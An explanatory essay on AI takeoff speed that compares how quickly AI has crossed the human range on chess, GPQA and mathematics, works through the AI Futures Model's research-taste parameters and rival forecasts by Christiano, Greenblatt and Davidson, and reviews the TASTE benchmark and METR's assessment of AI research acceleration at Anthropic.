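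The quickest case is GPQA, the test of graduate-level science published in November 2023. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% with full use of the web, and experts in the right field scored 65%. GPT-4, released in March that year, scored 39%. In September 2024, o1 scored 78% on a harder subset, on which experts recruited by OpenAI scored about 70%. AI models therefore went from just above the non-experts to above the experts in about 18 months. However, GPQA is a multiple-choice test, on which memory for facts helps a great deal.

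These crossings took months or a few years, longer than the "few moments" in Bostrom's talk. As a rough test of Yudkowsky's drawing, one forum writer reasoned that if GPT-2 (2019) was about as capable as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) was already above the village idiot, an AI as capable as Einstein should have followed within about a year. AI took more than two years after GPT-4 to reach the level of the famous open problems, and even then the leading models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own office work. A single date for crossing the human range would therefore leave out most of what happened.

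### Computing power, money and the width of the range

AI can cross the human range quickly because the range is narrow or because developers are increasing computing power quickly. If the range is *D* doublings of computing power wide, and computing power doubles *r* times a year, the crossing takes *D*/*r* years. Developers can shorten the crossing by spending more to raise *r*, even if *D* stays the same.

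Grace estimates that a chess program gains 30 to 60 rating points each time its hardware doubles in power. At that rate, crossing the human range of 2,082 points, from 800 to Carlsen's peak of 2882, takes 35 to 69 doublings. If hardware doubles every 18 months, better hardware alone would take 52 to 104 years to cross it. The actual crossing took 49 years, so programmers must have contributed a good deal. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* provides similar evidence. In 1984 the leading program had a rating of 1631 on a 4 MHz chip, and in 2005 a program passed human level on a 1,200 MHz chip. That 300-fold increase in clock speed is about eight doublings, which would add at most 500 of the roughly 1,200 points gained. The rest came from better programs and from chips that did more in each cycle.

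If developers doubled the hardware every six months instead, the same 35 to 69 doublings would take 17 to 35 years. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown at close to that rate, about four- or fivefold a year. Some of that growth comes from better chips and much of it from larger budgets, which can't keep growing much faster than the economy forever.

Faster growth in computing power doesn't fully explain why AI has recently crossed the human range more quickly. If computing power had grown three times as fast, AI would have crossed the range in chess in about 16 years instead of 49, which is still several times longer than language models needed in mathematics or programming. The remaining difference could come from better training methods, narrower human ranges, methods that gain more from each doubling of computing power, or the broad training that language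 models receive before they are tested on a particular task.

A commenter on Alexander's post explained why the old chess programs gained so little. They searched through possible moves and replies, and each extra move multiplied the number of positions to search. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, even a very efficient search needs about six times as much computation to look ahead one more move by either side. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that increase takes nearly four years. Strong human players instead learn to ignore most moves, as AlphaGo later did in Go.

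Grace suggested that the methods people use to think might scale much better. Her rough calculation has three steps:

1. Brain size has an SD of about 10%, so a brain twice the usual size is about seven SDs above average on a logarithmic scale.
2. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so doubling it would add about two SDs of intelligence.
3. One SD of chess skill is about 300 rating points. If intelligence accounts for half of that, two SDs of intelligence add about 300 points.

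If each doubling of computing power adds 300 rating points, a chess program would cross the human range in seven doublings. At one doubling every six months, that would take three and a half years.

Grace called the correlations problematic, and later studies found lower ones. With correlations of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence and 0.24 between mental ability and chess skill, the gain falls from 300 points to about 95. That is still more than chess programs gained, but the human range becomes 22 doublings wide and takes 11 years to cross. The calculation also assumes that enlarging a brain would have the same effect as natural size differences between people, even far beyond the size of any human brain.

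### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky's main case for fast progress, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, rests on the evolution of our ancestors over about five million years, not on differences between people. Human brains are around four times as large as chimpanzees', but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so our ancestors would have become human much sooner if larger brains had been enough.

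Yudkowsky saw no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before. He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and save the energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so more thinking must have been worth the extra energy. Evolution made these improvements by blind trial and error, and Yudkowsky concluded that AIs doing research who could redesign their own minds should improve much faster.

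Yudkowsky described self-improvement with a number *k* from nuclear physics. Each improvement a mind makes to itself leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to about ten in total, and then the process dies out. If *k* is above 1, the process keeps growing. He therefore expected a machine either to get stuck without outside help or to take off, with only a narrow band of steady progress in between. He thought the takeoff might last years, months, days or seconds.

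An obvious objection is that language was a one-time gain. It lets people share knowledge, and there are far more of us than chimpanzees, so we reached the Moon partly because millions of people could build on each other's work. A machine that already has language can't gain it again. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have only just crossed the threshold of being able to share knowledge. Machines might be able to copy a skill directly from one mind to another or make a thousand Einsteins, which people can't do.

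The argument also fits awkwardly with the Pareto-style one. Grace pointed out in the comments on her post that the gap between the best chimpanzee and the best human comes from better design, while much of the gap between two people may come from faults in the same design. A short evolutionary path from chimpanzees to humans would then be evidence that better designs are easy to find, but a small gap between Einstein and the village idiot would not be. Yudkowsky himself drew no strong conclusion from John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as an example of extreme intelligence. He thought von Neumann's achievements showed that factors other than brain size can greatly increase scientific output, not that a slightly larger brain can.

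*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the best-known reply. Its author, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had by then replaced the economist Robin Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argues that evolution favored traits that helped individual chimpanzees survive and reproduce, not skill at science or technology. When small changes made culture possible, our ancestors quickly became good at things evolution had never selected for. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find such changes early and exploit them gradually. A machine with a chimpanzee's overall level of ability would be very unlike a chimpanzee, because its developers would have made it as useful as they could.

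Christiano adds that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. This is slow only compared with a fast takeoff, since doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year. In a passage that he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, Christiano also argues that a slower takeoff means faster progress beforehand, because weaker AI would already be changing the world.

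*Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions how easily evolution could have produced culture even if it had been selecting for it. Chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills, and parrots can pronounce words, but no animal other than humans has even the beginnings of a language. The comparison with AI then depends on whether developers will keep trying every simple but powerful change. They have not always tried such changes promptly. OpenAI's o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, made large gains in mathematics and science in 2024, more than two years after researchers learned that writing out steps improved a model's answers. But rivals released similar models within months, which is closer to Christiano's picture than to one project leaving everyone else behind.

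Recent progress is a mixed result for both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expected companies to sell useful but limited AI for years before anyone built a system that surpassed people at everything, and they have done so. Yudkowsky expected steady progress only within a narrow band of ability, but progress within that band has lasted several years. These systems have had a great deal of human help, though, so they do not test what a machine would do alone. A doubling of world output in four years would confirm Christiano's slow takeoff, but that has not happened yet.

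In estimates published in early 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky gave this outcome at least twice the probability, it favours his forecast over Christiano's by a factor of at least two. This is modest evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics, but both men thought the result unlikely, and it came after several years of visible improvement.

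### Small steps near Einstein's level

A newer argument places the rapid gains at the very top of the human range. In *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, the pseudonymous forum writer Towards Keeperhood (2024) starts with the example of Einstein. In 1905, while working at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in packets called quanta, explained the random motion of particles in a liquid, and developed special relativity. Towards Keeperhood argues that Einstein was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet achieved far more, and that his brain didn't need three times as much training as a physics professor's. On this view, some small changes to a mind near that level must have very large effects, and an AI could make a sudden leap there even without improving itself.

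Nobody has measured how far ahead of his colleagues Einstein was. The bell curve of IQ scores gives no reason to think that his lead was small, because test publishers choose that shape. A commenter reconstructed the argument for a small lead as starting from a bell curve, on which the most intelligent person is probably only slightly ahead of the next. Other commenters doubted that his advantage was intelligence in the usual sense, and suggested creativity or a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas.

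Another commenter thought that Einstein's record shows only what happens when someone is ahead of everyone else. Suppose one physicist needs five years to solve each major problem and a rival working on the same problems needs six. The first physicist will make every discovery first, despite being only a fifth faster. This explanation fits special relativity fairly well, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics. It fits light quanta badly, because no rival seems to have been only a year behind Einstein on that problem. Most physicists rejected the idea for years, including Robert Millikan, whose own experiments confirmed Einstein's predictions. The Nobel committee gave Einstein the 1921 prize for the law he derived from the theory and did not mention the theory.

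A reply similar to Christiano's about chimpanzees also applies to Einstein. Our ancestors had little use for abstract physics, so evolution may have left most brains poorly adjusted for it, and a lucky combination of genes could release ability that was already there. Savants may be another example. AI developers deliberately train their models for abstract reasoning, so the models should have less unused ability left to release. If this is right, Einstein's lead over his colleagues is a poor guide to what will happen when a model reaches his level.

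If Towards Keeperhood is right, modest improvements to a model that reasons about as well as a leading scientist should bring a burst of discoveries. AI's progress from Olympiad gold to famous open problems in under a year and a half looks like such a burst, but its speed doesn't show that the improvement behind it was small. Developers greatly increased computing power over the same period, and a machine can attempt a problem thousands of times and use software to check each proof.

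A better test would be to give successive versions of one model the same list of open problems, chosen in advance, with the same number of attempts. If 10% more training computation doubled the number of problems solved, that would directly support the near-genius argument. If doubling the number took ten times as much computation, then AI crossed the human range quickly mainly because developers had the money to buy that much more computation.

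## How takeoff models turn human variation into forecasts

To predict a takeoff, forecasters need to know how much more an AI can do after another tenfold increase in computation, even once it is better than any human. Nobody can measure that in advance, so several forecasters have estimated it from differences between people. The most detailed attempt is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025, updated in 2026). The same group wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in about a year. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, describes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

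The model's takeoff forecast depends heavily on *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Two researchers with the same computers and programmers can make very different progress if one picks better experiments.

### From taste to faster research

The model measures AI progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Progress goes round a loop:

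1. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of a lab's coding, and the lab can run more experiments.
2. Researchers, human or AI, choose the experiments. Their taste determines how much the lab learns from each one.
3. The lab's research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the average taste of its researchers.
4. Research effort makes the software more efficient, but each further gain takes more effort because the easy ideas go first.
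5. More efficient software raises effective compute, which improves the next AI's coding and taste.

Once AI does all the coding, additional coding helps less and less because the lab runs short of computation for experiments. So in the fastest takeoffs, most of the later acceleration comes from research taste.

The model assumes that human research taste has a log-normal distribution. If the median researcher gets a value of 1 from each experiment, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7. That researcher is about 3.09 SDs above the median, so each SD multiplies value by 3.7^(1/3.09), or about 1.53.

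AI taste rises by a fixed number of these SDs each time effective compute grows tenfold. Because each SD multiplies value by the same factor, an AI's taste *T* is a power of effective compute *E*:

*T* ∝ *E*^*m*

In the median case, *m* is 0.248, so a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies taste by 10^0.248, or 1.77. This is a gain of about 1.35 SDs.

### When progress feeds on itself

Whether taste alone can keep research accelerating depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. The model represents this with β, which is 0.315 in the median case. Each time software efficiency doubles, the next doubling takes 2^0.315 times as much research effort, or 24% more. Over the same doubling, the AI's taste improves by a factor of 2^0.248, or 19%. This raises effective research effort by less than the 24% needed, so the next doubling takes about 5% longer.

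Taste itself doubles only after about four doublings of efficiency, and the delays add up. Each doubling of taste takes

*b* = 2^(β/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before, which is about 1.2 in the median case. If *m* is greater than β, *b* is below 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, since it needs no extra computers or programmers.

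Suppose the first doubling of taste takes a year. If *b* is 1.2, four doublings take 5.4 years. If *b* is 0.7, they take 2.5 years, and the formula allows an unlimited number of doublings within 3.3 years. The full model avoids this by capping taste.

Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the model's simulations, and in 17% of them *b* is below 0.7. Progress can continue in the others because the lab keeps buying computers. In the median simulation, AI takes about five years to go from automating all coding to superintelligence. With Lifland's estimates, the model gave a 26% chance that this would take less than a year. He raised the figure to 30% to allow for things the model leaves out, such as AI speeding up the design and manufacture of chips.

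Human variation enters the forecast through the figure of 3.7. The table shows what happens if we change it and keep the median values for β and for SDs gained per order of magnitude (OOM):

| Best researcher's value per experiment (median = 1) | Growth in AI taste per OOM | Time for each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 times | 2.6 times as long |
| 3.7 | 1.77 times | 1.2 times as long |
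| 5.3 | 2.07 times | equally long |
| 8 | 2.48 times | 0.87 times as long |

The model predicts a faster takeoff the more the best researchers outperform ordinary ones, which quantifies the third step of the Pareto-style argument. The same formula can also express the opposing argument, that AI will need a long time to cross a wide human range. If AI needs more computation to gain each SD, *m* is smaller and progress is slower. The model can therefore represent both readings of human inequality, but it requires good estimates of how much the best researchers outperform ordinary ones and how much computation AI needs to gain each SD.

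### Estimating taste

The evidence for either quantity is thin. The model's developers asked 12 people how much better the best researchers are than others, to find out whether an SD is worth as much near the top of the range as lower down. Assuming 1,000 researchers, the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times the gain per SD between the median and the top. Assuming 100 researchers, the ratio was 0.95. The answers are consistent with a log-normal distribution, which implies a ratio of 1, but they are opinions about a quantity that none of the respondents could measure.

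Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* says there is no known good way to quantify researcher quality. METR's RE-Bench, one of the better attempts, uses small, isolated tasks, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code. Salaries aren't a good measure either, because companies also pay top researchers for managing teams and for knowing the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run.

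To estimate how quickly AI will gain taste, AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Crossing that range took from about 18 months on GPQA to 49 years in chess, so the forecast depends on which of these tasks taste resembles. In the model, the time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to this estimate.

By the time of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group had seen early results from P-Zero Research's new test of taste. Lifland raised his ratio of best to median researcher from 3.7 to 4, and his estimate of how fast AI gains taste by about a tenth. If everything else stays at the earlier median, *b* falls from 1.2 to about 1.07. A colleague chose a ratio of 4.35 and a rate 28% above Lifland's old one, which gives a *b* of 0.92. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, already used a ratio of 4 and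 a rate 43% above Lifland's old one, which gives 0.89. The three work on the same model, and their estimates of the best researcher's advantage differ by less than a tenth, but Lifland's values imply that progress slows down and the other two sets imply that it speeds up.

The same update makes very fast takeoffs less likely for another reason. Earlier versions let a lab benefit from better algorithms immediately, but a lab has to train a new AI system with them first. The developers had overlooked this delay, and they suspect there are others they haven't thought of.

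### Two gaps above the best researcher

One of the model's milestones is a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over a lab's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. Without a specified unit, this definition depends on the scale used to measure skill, for the same reason that Carlsen's lead over the median chess player does. AI Futures Project specifies in a footnote that the leads are measured in standard deviations (SDs). It finds the AI's percentile among an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar researchers and converts that percentile into SDs on a bell curve.

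The best human is 3.09 SDs above the median, and the milestone is three times as far above it, at 9.27 SDs. If we ignore the model's ceiling on taste, an AI at the milestone gets 3.7³, or about 51, times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher.

We could also measure the gaps as differences in value per experiment. If the median is 1, the best human is at 3.7, a gap of 2.7. Adding two more gaps of that size gives 3.7 + 5.4, or about 9 times the median.

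Improvement can also be measured by rank. Among 1,000 researchers, moving from the median to the top means rising from 500th place to first, a 500-fold improvement. Two more improvements of that size would make the AI the best of 1,000 × 500², or 250 million, researchers. On a bell curve, that is about 5.8 SDs above the median, and the AI's taste would be about 11 times the median.

| Scale for the gaps | Value per experiment (median = 1) | Effective compute needed beyond the best human's level |
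|---|---|---|
| SDs | 51 | 38,000 times |
| Log rank among 1,000 | 11 | 97 times |
| Value per experiment | 9 | 38 times |

The last column uses the median rate at which AI taste grows. All three versions are "twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median", yet reaching one takes a thousand times as much effective compute as reaching another. To interpret a forecast of when a superintelligent researcher will arrive, a reader needs to know which scale the forecaster used.

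The log-normal assumption matters more than the choice of milestone, because it affects how fast the AI improves, while moving the milestone changes only when the AI counts as having reached it. If each SD added a fixed amount of value instead of multiplying it, and the best human were still worth 3.7 median researchers, an AI at 9.27 SDs would be worth about 9 median researchers instead of 51. Each doubling of its value would take more OOMs than the last, so taste alone could not keep progress accelerating for long. Both assumptions give the same values for the median and the best human, so we would need accurate measurements of the researchers in between to tell which assumption fits better.

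### Rank or standard deviations

A simpler forecast leaves out the loop and estimates how far a given amount of progress would carry an AI that already matches top humans. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that better software would add about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. He suggests that each order of magnitude could give a lab three times as many copies of its AI, with each copy 25% faster and also better at its work.

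He describes the improvement in quality as a 20-fold better rank in a profession, such as going from the 2,000th best software engineer to the 100th best. An AI that already ranks first can keep rising if we imagine more Earths, so a further tenfold improvement makes it the best across ten Earths. He also describes the improvement as a gain of 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude.

The two give similar results at first but diverge over six OOMs. In a research field of two million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, and an AI that starts in about 100th place is 4 SDs above it. If each OOM improves the AI's rank 20-fold, after six it is the best of 1.3 trillion people, or about 7.1 SDs above the median. If each OOM instead adds 1.2 SDs, it reaches 11.2 SDs. If each SD multiplied the value of the AI's work by 1.53, as in the AI Futures Model, its work would be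 worth almost six times as much at 11.2 SDs as at 7.1.

Greenblatt prefers SDs because he thinks forecasts in ranks make progress above the human range too slow. He points to Go, where he believes the best program that could be built today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under a forecast in ranks, reaching that level would take a huge amount of extra computation. In a forecast in SDs, each step up corresponds to a larger increase in the number of Earths needed to produce a player that good. Near the very top of the human range, however, he expects rank to be more accurate, since AI has historically crossed that region more slowly than the SD version predicts.

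Go is good evidence that machines can far surpass people, but weaker evidence about research, because contests can turn small advantages in skill into lopsided results. We can't infer from a program's winning record how much more a similarly superior scientist would learn from each experiment.

Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 SDs comes partly from exams. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs on the American law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of a graduate admission test, and 1.9 on an advanced school calculus exam. The average gain was 1.2 SDs, with roughly 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's later reasoning models also improved by about one SD per step in competitive programming and mathematics, and he thinks each step was roughly an order of magnitude more effective compute.

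Other evidence points to faster gains. Greenblatt assumes that a one-SD increase in brain size adds 12% to volume and comes with a 0.3 SD increase in IQ. Ten times the volume is about 20 such increases, so it should add 6 SDs, or 3 if an OOM of training compute enlarges the model only by a factor of the square root of ten. Using the correlation of 0.19 that Nave and colleagues found lowers these figures to about 3.9 and 1.9. The Go program AlphaGo Zero seems to have gained between 2 and 4 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt gives the brain comparison little weight and says his own estimate has "huge error bars".

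The AI Futures Model's rate of about 1.35 SDs per OOM is close to Greenblatt's. The agreement isn't strong support for either estimate, because Lifland commented on Greenblatt's draft and both estimates rely on how AI has moved through the human range on other tasks. Greenblatt also mixes SDs from different groups of people. An SD among everyone who takes the SAT differs from an SD among professional researchers, who are a selected group.

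He also uses a method that doesn't require converting progress into OOMs. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to the level of its best few researchers. If the next year brings as much progress as five years at the earlier pace, AI should advance by another 2.5 gaps of that size. It would then take less than ten months to reach the "superintelligent AI researcher", which is two gaps above the best human. The method assumes that if progress looked steady on some scale below human level, it will continue on that scale above human level. He warns that differences between AI models may not resemble differences between people.

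### More researchers instead of better ones

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden express improvements in AI as numbers of researchers. Their main evidence is the growing efficiency of software. If a better algorithm lets a lab run the same AI with half the computation, the lab can run twice as many copies on the same chips. According to AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden then raise their estimate because better software also makes AI more capable, and they convert this extra capability into an equivalent number of researchers working in parallel.

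The conversion from taste to numbers of researchers depends on how much extra researchers help. Suppose output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, because they get in each other's way and have to share computers. A lab would then need 3.7², or about 14, times as many median researchers to match a staff who all had the taste of its best researcher. If output grows with the fourth root, the lab would need about 187 times as many. When experiments are the bottleneck, perhaps no number would be enough. AI Futures Project considers numbers of researchers a much less natural unit than taste. The advantage of using numbers is that copies are easy to count.

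The AI 2027 takeoff forecast used yet another method. It listed a series of milestones, estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each one to the next, and then shortened these times according to how much AI would be speeding up the work. Some of the estimates accounted for diminishing returns with a number *r*, where a value above 1 meant that progress accelerated. The forecast set *r* at 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, so each doubling of AI's speed-up took between 0.64 and 0.78 times as long as the last.

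In the newer model, *m*/β corresponds to *r*, and its median value is only 0.79. AI Futures Project concludes that most of the difference must come from slower growth in AI taste. The ratio of best to median researcher is not the main reason, since the group had already estimated it for AI 2027. Neither is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, since the newer model's assumptions about it are fairly optimistic.

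### Extrapolating beyond people

An AI 9.27 SDs above the median is far outside human experience. On a bell curve, about one researcher in 10²⁰ would be that good, and 10²⁰ is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. Nobody knows whether such a researcher would come up with experiments 51 times as valuable as the median researcher's, or whether experiments that valuable exist.

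The developers can reply that the ceiling on taste makes their curve flatten at high levels, and that the log-normal formula is meant to approximate the region around the human range. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast for the first step beyond humans, but it doesn't help much with the date for superintelligence, which also depends on where the ceiling is. Greenblatt argues more generally that the best AI researchers seem far better than the median, so returns to ability haven't started to shrink near the top of the human range, and we shouldn't expect them to vanish immediately above it. He still thinks it plausible that they shrink sharply a little further on.

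Another objection is that an AI has to test its ideas, however good they are, and experiments on large models take a great deal of computation. The takeoff model includes this limit for coding. Lifland's 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times, so he is very unsure how severe the limit is. Taste avoids the limit by increasing the value of each experiment, which is why the model's fastest takeoffs depend on taste.

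But taste may need experiments too, because researchers develop it by seeing what works, and some of what they learn goes out of date as the field moves on. In the model, AI taste grows only with effective compute, however many experiments the lab has run. A shortage of experiments could therefore slow the growth of taste more than the model predicts. Automated coding could instead speed it up by letting researchers see more results. Lifland also expects a lab with an enormous amount of AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute.

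The way the model averages taste across a lab is easier to criticise. In the model, AI first replaces the researchers it surpasses, and the lab's taste is the average of those who remain. In a human lab with the assumed distribution, the average is about 1.09 times the median, and the top 1% of researchers account for under 3% of the lab's total taste. But in real labs, a few senior people choose the directions that hundreds of others follow, so the taste of the best researchers counts for much more than their share of the staff.

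This matters for the forecast when AI catches up with the best human. If every researcher follows their own taste, replacing them all with AI at that level raises the lab's taste from 1.09 to 3.7, a 3.4-fold gain. If the best researcher already directs everyone, the lab gains almost nothing until the AI surpasses that person. The developers had planned to change the average but ran out of time, and they note that a faithful version would have to divide up each researcher's computing budget. They also leave out the possibility that people and AI have different strengths and choose better experiments together than either would alone.

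### Testing AI's taste

Researchers have also tested AI taste directly. For the benchmark in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The human scores were very noisy. Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

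Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. All the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Part of the weakness seems to have little to do with taste. Each proposal answered a question about safety research. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs.

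The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in P-Zero's unpublished results, Claude Opus 5 was on a par with "expert humans" at choosing between research options where a computer can check the outcome. But the same model scored close to chance on Baig and colleagues' benchmark. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors distinguished taste in research that is easy to check from taste in research that is hard to check. Tests of the first kind of taste are cheaper to build, and the author expected models to improve much faster at it because developers will train on those tests.

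For the AI Futures Model, the easy kind may be enough at first, since a lab can test a new training method and see whether the resulting model scores higher. Human agreement is also an imperfect standard, because a proposal that most researchers dislike might turn out well, and Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals to see. But if experienced researchers agree so little on which ideas are good, probably no one can say whether the best researcher is worth 3.7 median researchers or 5.3, the value at which the AI Futures Model's median case begins to accelerate.

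### Acceleration at Anthropic

The other new evidence is about the speed of AI research. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

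Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when other companies' models are included, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

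METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a separate assessment, METR judged that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

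Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a larger speed-up for researchers. Training compute contributes part of the progress and has not sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Faster research also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

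A much smaller improvement in taste would have the same effect. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so doubling or tripling it would make software improve two to three times as fast. That increase is smaller than the assumed gap between a median researcher and the best one. The public part of METR's assessment doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from AI writing code and how much, if any, came from AI choosing better experiments.

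Some of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from giving researchers more computation for experiments, which is separate from the computation used to train final models. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong incentive to provide more of it when its researchers become more productive. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the computation for experiments speeds up software progress by 37% even if labour stays the same. After accounting for this effect, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half.

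In the AI Futures Model, faster coding, more computation for experiments and better research taste have different effects over the next few years. Once experiments are the bottleneck, further gains in coding speed accelerate research less and less. Computation for experiments can grow only as fast as the company can buy or reassign chips. Better taste can keep research accelerating without faster coding or more computation, but only if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find.
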